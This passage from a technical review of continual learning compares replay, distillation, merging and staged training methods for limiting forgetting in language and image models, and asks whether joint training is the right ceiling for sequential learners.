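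Plain LoRA did the most damage to the largest model. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points and ended at 47.4, below the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model's 48.1. Marek and colleagues found the opposite when they compared models of different sizes with the same starting loss. Riemer and colleagues' larger models lost a larger fraction of their scores as well as more points, so their higher starting scores do not fully explain the larger losses.

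Riemer and colleagues tried self-generated replay but could not get samples varied enough to make a meaningful difference. How a model generates its replay data may therefore matter a good deal.

### Replaying the model's own answers

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) test this directly in *InstructReplay*. Before fine-tuning, the model answers 9,600 general instructions once. During fine-tuning, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.25 keeps its predictions on these saved answers close to the original ones. Each training step uses 32 examples of new facts and 32 saved answers.

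InstructReplay was compared with seven other methods by fine-tuning three models, each with about 3 to 4 billion parameters, on energy and engineering documents and on recent biomedical articles. Averaged over the six combinations of model and domain, standard fine-tuning raised accuracy on questions about the new facts by 15.2 percentage points but lowered scores on five general benchmarks by 28.1 points. InstructReplay raised accuracy by 15.5 points and lowered the benchmark scores by 2.4.

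InstructReplay was compared with seven other methods in six settings, and it dominated the other method in 35 of the 42 comparisons. In the remaining seven, the other method's gain on the new facts was at most 3.1 points higher, but it had at least 2.33 points more forgetting. Dominance does not depend on how we weigh new facts against old skills, so it is stronger evidence than a higher combined score.

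Controlled comparisons varied the text to which the penalty applied.

| Replayed text | Gain on new facts | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| Answers to the new factual questions | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Samples generated without an instruction | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| The model's own answers to instructions | 15.5 | 2.4 |

The model learned a similar amount in all four cases, so most of the difference in forgetting did not come from learning less. The third row uses Marek and colleagues' sampling with Shi and colleagues' training settings, so it doesn't test the full original method. The result in the second row also differs from Riemer and colleagues' finding that a penalty on the new task's examples could remove most forgetting. The two papers used different models, tasks and forms of the penalty, and Riemer and colleagues trained only LoRA matrices, so the reason for the difference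 is unclear.

### Replay on Demand

A fixed replay share treats all old data alike throughout training, although a model may forget some of them quickly and others hardly at all. Thede and colleagues choose replay examples according to how much the model has forgotten. Their method gives each candidate text x the score

ρ(x) = current loss on x − reference loss on x

The reference for old text is the original model, so the score measures forgetting. New text is scored against a model trained to convergence on the new data alone, which measures how much is left to learn. Each training step draws on about 2,048 candidates, half old and half new, and uses the 1,024 with the highest scores. Replay starts near zero, because nothing has been forgotten yet, and increases as the model forgets.

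The user no longer has to choose a replay share, but the method still treats one unit of forgetting on old text as equal to one unit of possible learning on new text. Thede and colleagues suggest adding a weight for users who want a different balance.

The table gives their results for Nemotron-12B on legal text. Model merging averages the parameters of the original model and a model trained without replay, and the percentage is the second model's share.

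| Method | Loss on legal text | Rise in general loss | Fall in benchmark score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% replay | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% replay | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| 50% replay | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Merging, 40% | 1.100 | 0.135 | 0.5 |
| Merging, 80% | 0.970 | 0.390 | 6.4 |
| Replay on Demand | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |

At the same loss on legal text, Replay on Demand raised general loss by 0.071, compared with 0.125 for 10% replay, a reduction of 43%. But it used 21% replay on average, and compared with a fixed share of 20%, the reduction was only about 13%, with a slightly lower loss on legal text. The method also needs an extra reference model and a forward pass over every candidate, so it uses more computation for the same number of training tokens.

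In a separate experiment on German text, Replay on Demand gave more protection to the categories of old data that the model was most likely to forget, replaying them at up to 2.1 times their share of the old data. Fixed replay reduced forgetting overall, but the categories that the model forgot most without replay were still the ones it forgot most. Although Replay on Demand ranks old and new text together, its scores keep some of the information that a single average loss on the old data would hide.

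### Empirical trade-off curves and the Pareto front

Researchers usually compare these methods using empirical trade-off curves. They train a model at each of several settings, such as replay shares of 10%, 20% and 50%, plot its loss on the old task against its loss on the new task, and keep the points that no other run dominates. The curve alone does not show how much better the true Pareto front is.

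The earlier example with L₁ = a² + 3b² and L₂ = (a + b − 2)² shows why. Naive training on task 1 and then task 2 ends with losses of (4, 0), but (3, 0) is achievable. Zero loss on task 2 therefore requires three units of forgetting, and the fourth is avoidable. If a new method reached (3.5, 0), it would show that naive training was inefficient. Without the formulas, though, nobody could tell whether the remaining 3.5 units came from conflict between the tasks or from further inefficiency.

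A successful run puts an upper limit on how much general loss must rise because of conflict between the old and new tasks. Replay on Demand reached a loss of 0.967 on legal text with a rise of 0.071 in general loss. Apart from measurement error, the unavoidable rise at that level of legal performance is therefore at most 0.071, and it could be zero.

Part of the slope of a trade-off curve can come from the amount of training. Nemotron-12B, trained on German text with 65% replay, ended with a German loss of 1.872, compared with 1.793 without replay. Doubling the training tokens lowered the loss with replay to 1.808 and left the rise in general loss at 0.051, although benchmark scores fell by a further point. About four-fifths of the extra German loss with replay was therefore due to too little training, not to conflict with the old data.

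### How the choice of measure changes the curve

How much a model appears to forget depends heavily on the test used. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 44.9 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but by only 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The fine-tuned models still assigned high probability to the right options, but their typical answers to IFEval prompts had shrunk from 190 words to 20. A trade-off curve based on MMLU alone would show almost no forgetting. The benchmarks in Marek and colleagues' Llama experiment and in Thede and colleagues' work were also multiple-choice, so they might miss this kind of damage.

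The ranking of two methods can also reverse when performance on old tasks is measured differently. In the legal results, merging at 40% raised the general loss slightly more than 10% replay did, but it lowered benchmark scores by only 0.5 points, compared with 6.7 for replay. When Thede and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3.5-9B, on German, Replay on Demand raised the general loss less than 17% replay did (0.028 against 0.035) but lowered benchmark scores more (6.1 points against 5.2). Qwen's pretraining data are not public, so they replayed Nemotron's data instead, which may not accurately reflect what Qwen had forgotten.

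Methods that score similarly at a model's output can differ in its internal layers. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) evaluates the output layer separately from the backbone, the layers that produce the features it uses. On a set of banking questions, three methods all forgot very severely at the output, with scores below −82. In the backbone, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning (−1.91 against −3.71) but also gained less for new tasks (2.70 against 6.06). Across methods, backbones that kept more of the old structure tended to gain less for new tasks, even where the conflict seemed largely gone from the output scores.

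### Unequal tuning

A new method can also beat a trade-off curve because its designers tuned it more carefully than its competitors. Lai and colleagues took the hyperparameters for other methods from the original papers and code, and these may not suit their experiments. Shi and colleagues tuned InstructReplay's penalty weight and replay ratio on two of their six settings but left method-specific tuning of the other methods for later work. The other four settings are a better test, and in each of them InstructReplay's gain minus forgetting was at least 5.16 points higher than that of the best of the seven other methods.

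Thede and colleagues tuned the learning rate in preliminary runs, not specifically for Replay on Demand. They compared the method with several fixed replay shares, a stronger baseline than a single default. But they ran each setting only once, and they say that small differences between nearby points should not be treated as statistically significant. The narrow lead over 20% replay on legal text could therefore be noise, although the advantage over no replay is far too large for this to matter.

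## Whether joint training is the right standard of comparison

By definition, no sequential learner can get below the global minimum of the weighted sum of losses that joint training minimises. But when researchers use joint training as a ceiling, they usually mean the best possible performance on the tasks themselves. This assumes that joint training reaches the global minimum, that its weights are the ones we want, and that a low loss on the training data means a low loss on new data, any of which can be false.

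### The choice of weights

A model can perform better on a single task than a jointly trained model does. On the parabolas θ² and (θ − 2)², joint training with equal weights ends with a loss of 1 on task 2, while naive sequential training ends with a loss of 0. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) similarly reports that language models trained by reinforcement learning on mixed batches of chat and mathematics consistently did worse than the best specialist in each domain.

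Pooling the data can give weights that nobody would choose. *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* (Choi, Xin and colleagues, 2023) used web text with 16,745 times as much English as Gaelic. A common remedy is temperature sampling, which raises each language's share of the data to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With τ = 3.33, the ratio of English to Gaelic drops to about 19 to 1. Choi and colleagues tried four values of τ and chose 3.33 because it worked best for the small languages. Another value would have given a different joint model, and so a different standard for a sequential learner to meet.

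The weighted sum may also include a task that harms the others. Wu, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?*, suggest that a few tasks can be adversarial to the rest, and that a sequential learner may avoid some of the damage. In their tests, networks learned image features without labels, and each task was to make those features insensitive to one kind of change to the image. Continual learning often beat multi-task learning on three standard image datasets.

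### Four ways of training on the same data

A sequential learner can fall short of joint training even when its tasks all have the same distribution. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, divided image datasets at random into equal chunks and trained a network on one chunk at a time. With ten chunks of CIFAR-100 and a strong replay method, accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 73.7% for training on all the data at once and 53.0% for training on ten parts with different classes. About half of the drop from 73.7% to 53.0% therefore came from splitting the data rather than from differences between the parts.

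Lee and Storkey blamed forgetting. In runs with 50 chunks and no replay, the network classified every image in a chunk correctly just after training on that chunk, but its accuracy on those images soon fell to about the same as on new images.

Hess and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that forgetting is only part of the explanation. They compared four ways of training:

- **Offline joint training** trains one model from scratch on all the data.
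- **Incremental joint training** keeps training the same model as chunks arrive, always on all the data so far.
- **The ensemble** trains on one chunk at a time but saves a copy of the network after each. At test time it combines the features from all the saved copies.
- **Naive sequential training** trains on one chunk at a time and keeps only the latest network.

After training, they froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its features, using all the data. This tests whether the features are useful, whatever state the network's own output layer is in.

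The ensemble keeps every feature the sequential learner ever had, so its lead over naive training measures forgetting. The gap between the two kinds of joint training measures loss of plasticity, the tendency of networks to learn less well after repeated training. Hess and colleagues attribute the remaining gap, between the ensemble and incremental joint training, to the ensemble never being trained on all the data together, which they call the co-observation effect.

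Their explanation is that a feature may be useful across two datasets but unnecessary for either one alone. A network trained on the first dataset tends to find a simpler shortcut and never learns the shared feature, so perfect memory of what it did learn would not help.

They first tested this on handwritten digits. The first task was to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, and the second was to tell small digits (0 to 4) from large ones (5 to 9) in noisy images. The test was to tell odd from even in noisy images, which combines the first task's distinction with the second task's noise. The ensemble beat naive training, and both kinds of joint training beat the ensemble. The sequential learner had learned to handle noise, but in a way that helped less with telling odd from even.

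### Results on four identical chunks

This experiment was designed to show the effect, so the tests on ordinary images are more informative. Hess and colleagues split CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class set of larger photographs, into four random chunks each. They trained networks with labels on both datasets, and without labels on ImageNet-100 using two methods, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA. The table gives accuracy after the last chunk, averaged over three runs (six for I-JEPA).

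| Training | CIFAR-100, labels | ImageNet-100, labels | ImageNet-100, Barlow Twins | ImageNet-100, I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline joint | 75.18% | 83.68% | 76.42% | 69.35% |
| Incremental joint | 74.29% | 82.75% | 73.50% | 62.64% |
| Ensemble | 70.39% | 80.55% | 71.25% | 59.82% |
| Naive sequential | 64.64% | 78.27% | 69.25% | 53.83% |

The ensemble trails incremental joint training by 2.2 to 3.9 points, while forgetting causes a loss of 2.0 to 6.0 points by this measure. The ensemble also trailed incremental joint training when ImageNet-100 was divided into 8 or 12 chunks.

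The top two rows are relevant to the assumption that joint training reaches its minimum. Both kinds of joint training finish on the same data with the same objective, but with I-JEPA their accuracies differ by 6.7 points, which is more than the accuracy lost to forgetting. Either at least one of them did not reach the minimum, or they found different minima with features of different quality. In both cases, the "ceiling" depends on how the joint model was trained.

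Part of the difference may come from the training schedule. On CIFAR-100, every method had 9,750 steps per chunk, or 39,000 in total. Offline joint training used them for about 100 passes through the full dataset. Incremental joint training had the full dataset only for the last 9,750 steps, so it trained on each image from the last chunk about 25 times and each image from the first chunk about 208 times.

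### Whether the ensemble has a perfect memory

The ensemble is a substitute for a single network that learns sequentially and forgets nothing, which nobody can build. Hess and colleagues checked two ways the ensemble might be a poor substitute.

The ensemble has four times as many features as a single network, which could give it an unfair advantage. But compressing them to the number in a single network, by keeping the directions in which the features varied most, hardly changed accuracy, except with I-JEPA, where it fell by one point.

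A disadvantage of the ensemble is that its saved copies come from a learner that was forgetting all along. The third copy, for example, started from a network that had already lost some of what it learned from the first chunk. A network with a perfect memory could have built on that knowledge. A second ensemble tested whether this matters, using networks trained with distillation, which penalises a network for departing from its predecessor's outputs or features. It did little or no better. This is reassuring, but distillation is an imperfect memory, so the test cannot rule out a larger benefit from a perfect one.

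A more basic problem with calling the ensemble's memory perfect is that it stores everything the network learned, but not everything the network could have learned from the old data. For quadratic losses, recursive least squares reaches the exact joint optimum without using two tasks' data together, because it stores the shape of each old loss. So in principle, a learner could make up for not having the tasks' data together by storing more about the old losses. For a deep network, this might mean keeping all the data.

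The experiment also doesn't show that the network missed particular features linking the chunks. Each stage of sequential training on CIFAR-100 made about 100 passes through only 12,500 images, and a network trained on a small sample is more likely to pick up accidental patterns. This could explain much of the gap seen with random chunks of one dataset, which differ only by chance. The noisy digits are better evidence that the network missed shared features.

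### Replay and distillation

If seeing data together matters, replay should do more than prevent forgetting. Hess and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100 by storing 1,250, 6,250 or 12,500 images from each earlier chunk. By the last chunk, the stored images made up about 3%, 15% or 30% of the full dataset. For distillation, they used Learning without Forgetting with the network trained on labels and CaSSLe with Barlow Twins.

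| Method | Labels | Barlow Twins | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 3% | 79.41% | 69.68% | 54.79% |
| Replay, 15% | 80.55% | 71.63% | 56.59% |
| Distillation | 79.93% | 72.07% | not tested |
| Ensemble | 80.55% | 71.25% | 59.82% |
| Replay, 30% | 81.27% | 72.59% | 60.21% |
| Incremental joint | 82.75% | 73.50% | 62.64% |

They conclude that 15% replay roughly matches the ensemble, and that 30% replay closes half of the remaining gap to incremental joint training. Since the ensemble forgets nothing, they infer that the rest of replay's benefit comes from showing the network old and new data together. They believe distillation only preserves what the network already knows.

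The results support this only in part. Replay at 30% closes about 60% of the gap for Barlow Twins but only a third for the network trained with labels. For I-JEPA it closes about 14%, which is within the noise, and 15% replay falls well short of the ensemble. CaSSLe also beat the ensemble by 0.8 points without seeing any old images. A method that only preserved old knowledge should not beat a perfect memory, so the ensemble probably understates what a single network with a good memory could do.

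Hess and colleagues do not claim that the co-observation effect is generally as large as forgetting, and they have not tested it on very large models. They expect the effect to matter less when a learner starts from a pretrained network and changes it only slightly, because the network already has most of the useful features. This may explain why Momeni and Liu (2025) report, in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, that methods using large pretrained models now match joint training at classifying text and images.

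### Staged training with unequal datasets

Choi and colleagues had already found a case in 2023 where training in stages did better than joint training with fixed weights. Like Xin and colleagues before them, they trained networks to translate from English into two languages and traced a trade-off curve by trying nine fixed mixtures with several learning rates. They compared this curve with a two-stage method that

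1. trains on the language with more data,
2. resets the learning rate and the optimiser's internal state,
3. trains on a mixture of both languages.

For French and Romanian, the first stage lasted 400,000 steps and the second 50,000. The fixed-weight runs could use the same total.

French had 40.9 million training examples and Romanian only 0.6 million. On held-out text, the staged method beat the fixed-weight curve, with a clearly lower loss on Romanian and most of the performance on French preserved. It also beat the curve when Hindi, with 0.3 million examples, replaced Romanian. It did not improve on the curve for French with Chinese, which had 26 million. The loss on each of these two languages depended on how many examples of it the network had seen, and training on French was no substitute for Chinese data.

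Transfer was one cause of the improvement. A network that can already translate into French is a better starting point for Romanian than random parameters. This helped even with Hindi, which is much less like French.

The other main cause was that the network could stop training on Romanian before it overfitted. French needs a long training run, and with fixed weights the network sees Romanian throughout. The best fixed mixture for Romanian was 40% Romanian. At 1,024 examples per step, that would come to about 300 passes through the Romanian data over 450,000 steps. The best staged run used 50% Romanian for only 50,000 steps, or about 42 passes. A fixed share of about 6% would also give 42 passes, but the network learned less from each Romanian example when the share was low.

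Choi and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Neither resetting the optimiser during fixed-weight training nor using stronger dropout produced the same gain. The second stage also needed the French data, because training on Romanian alone made the network forget French and left it worse at Romanian than training on the mixture did.

The staged method had a higher training loss on Romanian than fixed weights, but a lower loss on held-out text. It therefore didn't beat the Pareto front of the training losses. It beat an empirical trade-off curve on held-out text, where a lower training loss was no longer an advantage. Because its second stage was joint, the method was in effect joint training with weights that changed once, rather than naive sequential training.

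The method also worked in a model with 13 billion parameters trained on five languages. Starting with English and then training on all five gave the best result in four of them, with the largest gains in the three smallest. The baseline here was one tuned mixture, because sweeping the weights of five languages would have taken too much compute. In a smaller model with a fixed total number of steps, a longer first stage helped the three small languages but made English and Hindi worse.

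Any joint learner with limited data can overfit. Wegel and colleagues point out that a more flexible family of models contains better trade-offs but makes them harder to find from a sample. For classification with K tasks, the worst-case number of labelled examples needed to come within ε of the best weighted sums grows like Kd/ε², where d measures the flexibility of the family. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many labels, whether or not the learner sees all the data at once.

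### Later work on the order of training data

Language model developers now often change the data mixture during pretraining. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a model trained in three phases, with the mixture changing 60% and 90% of the way through. *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) reports that gradually shifting a mixture of eight kinds of data from general web text towards Korean, code and mathematics consistently beat a fixed mixture. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TiKMiX*, estimated how much each kind of data was helping the model and adjusted the mixture to match, which also improved on fixed proportions. Beating one fixed mixture is weaker evidence than beating a whole curve of them, as Choi and colleagues did.

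Training in completely separate stages can do much worse than joint training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) compares joint training on language, image understanding and image generation with training on them one at a time, in all six possible orders. Every run used one trillion tokens in the same overall proportions. All six orders fell short of joint training on visual tasks, and replaying 12.5% of the earlier data helped only slightly. Forgetting could explain some of this gap, but the small benefit from replay fits the view of Hess and colleagues that seeing the data together also matters.

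In other experiments, sequential and joint training reach different trade-offs. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) trained models to reason in the language of the question. On languages outside the training data, a model trained first on English reasoning and then on other languages used the right language most often, but it forgot some of its English ability and was less accurate. Mixing all the data gave higher accuracy, and no other method dominated it.

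*Modular Gradient Surgery* found that mixed training generally gave higher chat scores and lower mathematics scores than sequential training. Among the sequential runs, learning chat before mathematics generally worked better than the reverse. *When Domains Interact* (2026) also found that order had large effects. Models that learned mathematics before science consistently did better than those that learned science first, and the order science, mathematics, logic gave the lowest average accuracy, about 56%. Because results depend on the order of training, a single sequential run is as arbitrary a baseline as a single joint mixture.

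### The stability gap

Two learners can reach the same result after performing very differently during training. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every update instead of only at the end of each task. With replay, accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply at the start of each new task and then partly recovered. They named this the stability gap. On one benchmark of 20 image tasks, the final average accuracy was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy on each old task averaged 0.5%. The gap was larger when the tasks were less alike.

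Replay only approximates the old losses, but this does not fully explain the gap. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, kept all the old data so that the network minimised the true joint loss, and the gap remained. On three tasks made from rotated handwritten digits, final accuracy averaged 97.5%, but the lowest accuracy on each old task averaged 86.7%.

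The same thing can happen with two linear regression tasks that share a minimiser. Suppose the losses are the earlier L₁ = (θ₁ − 1)² and L₂ = (θ₁ + θ₂)², and the learner has finished task 1 at (1, 0). It now minimises L₁ + L₂ by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1.

| Step | Parameters | L₁ | L₁ + L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.2) | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 2 | (0.72, −0.32) | 0.078 | 0.238 |
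| 3 | (0.696, −0.4) | 0.092 | 0.180 |
| 4 | (0.698, −0.459) | 0.091 | 0.148 |
| Limit | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The joint loss falls at every step, but the loss on task 1 rises before it falls. Task 1's gradient is zero at the start, so the first step follows only task 2's gradient. Task 1's gradient starts to correct the path only after the loss on task 1 has risen. Moving in a straight line from (1, 0) to (1, −1) would have kept the loss on task 1 at zero throughout.

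Neural networks can have such a path too. In *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues (2024) trained a network on half of an image dataset and then on all of it, so the old and new data had the same distribution. Accuracy on test images fell from 89% to 74% on CIFAR-10 and from 65% to 38% on CIFAR-100, and took about 3,500 to 4,500 updates to return consistently to its earlier level. The loss stayed low along the straight line between the network's parameters before and after the second stage, but gradient descent did not follow that line. Kamath and colleagues do not explain why accuracy falls even when the distribution stays the same.

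The gap also appears in reinforcement learning. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on simple balancing problems in which the tasks differed only in how the agent observed the system. The agents kept practising every earlier task in equal proportion. With all four algorithms, performance on old tasks dropped sharply after at least one change of task, then recovered partly or fully. For two of the algorithms, there was again no such drop along the straight line between the networks' weights at the end of successive tasks.

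Changes to the training method can reduce the gap. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) increases the new task's weight gradually from zero, which makes the drop much smaller. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) reduces the gap with dynamic gain scaling, which adjusts how strongly the network's units respond to their inputs. Hess and colleagues (2023) tried the gradient projection from gradient episodic memory. It helped slightly on the rotated digits, but on a harder benchmark it cut the final accuracy of joint training from 28.1% to 3.3%. Although the gap is common, they found no clear sign of it in some experiments with a single pass through the data.

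A temporary drop in performance may only waste computation if nobody uses the model until training ends. But when a robot keeps working while it learns, its lowest performance along the way may matter more than its final performance.

### Three meanings of matching joint training

Matching joint training, in the strictest sense, means ending with the same parameters. Recursive least squares does this for quadratic losses when the joint minimiser is unique. This standard is too strict for deep networks, because even two joint training runs with different random seeds end at different parameters.

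In a looser sense, a sequential learner matches joint training if it reaches the same training losses. The Ideal Continual Learner does this when the tasks have a common minimiser, though its parameters may differ from the joint learner's. If the tasks conflict, the losses must match on each task, because models with the same weighted sum of losses can make opposite trade-offs. In the example with two wells, the models near θ = 0.96 and θ = −0.96 have the same average loss, but each has a high loss on the task where the other has a low one.

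Most experiments on neural networks use a third meaning, equal performance on new data. Identical parameters guarantee equal performance, but identical training losses do not, because two minimisers can behave differently on new examples. A learner can also have higher training losses than joint training and still match or beat it on new data, as the staged translation models did on Romanian.
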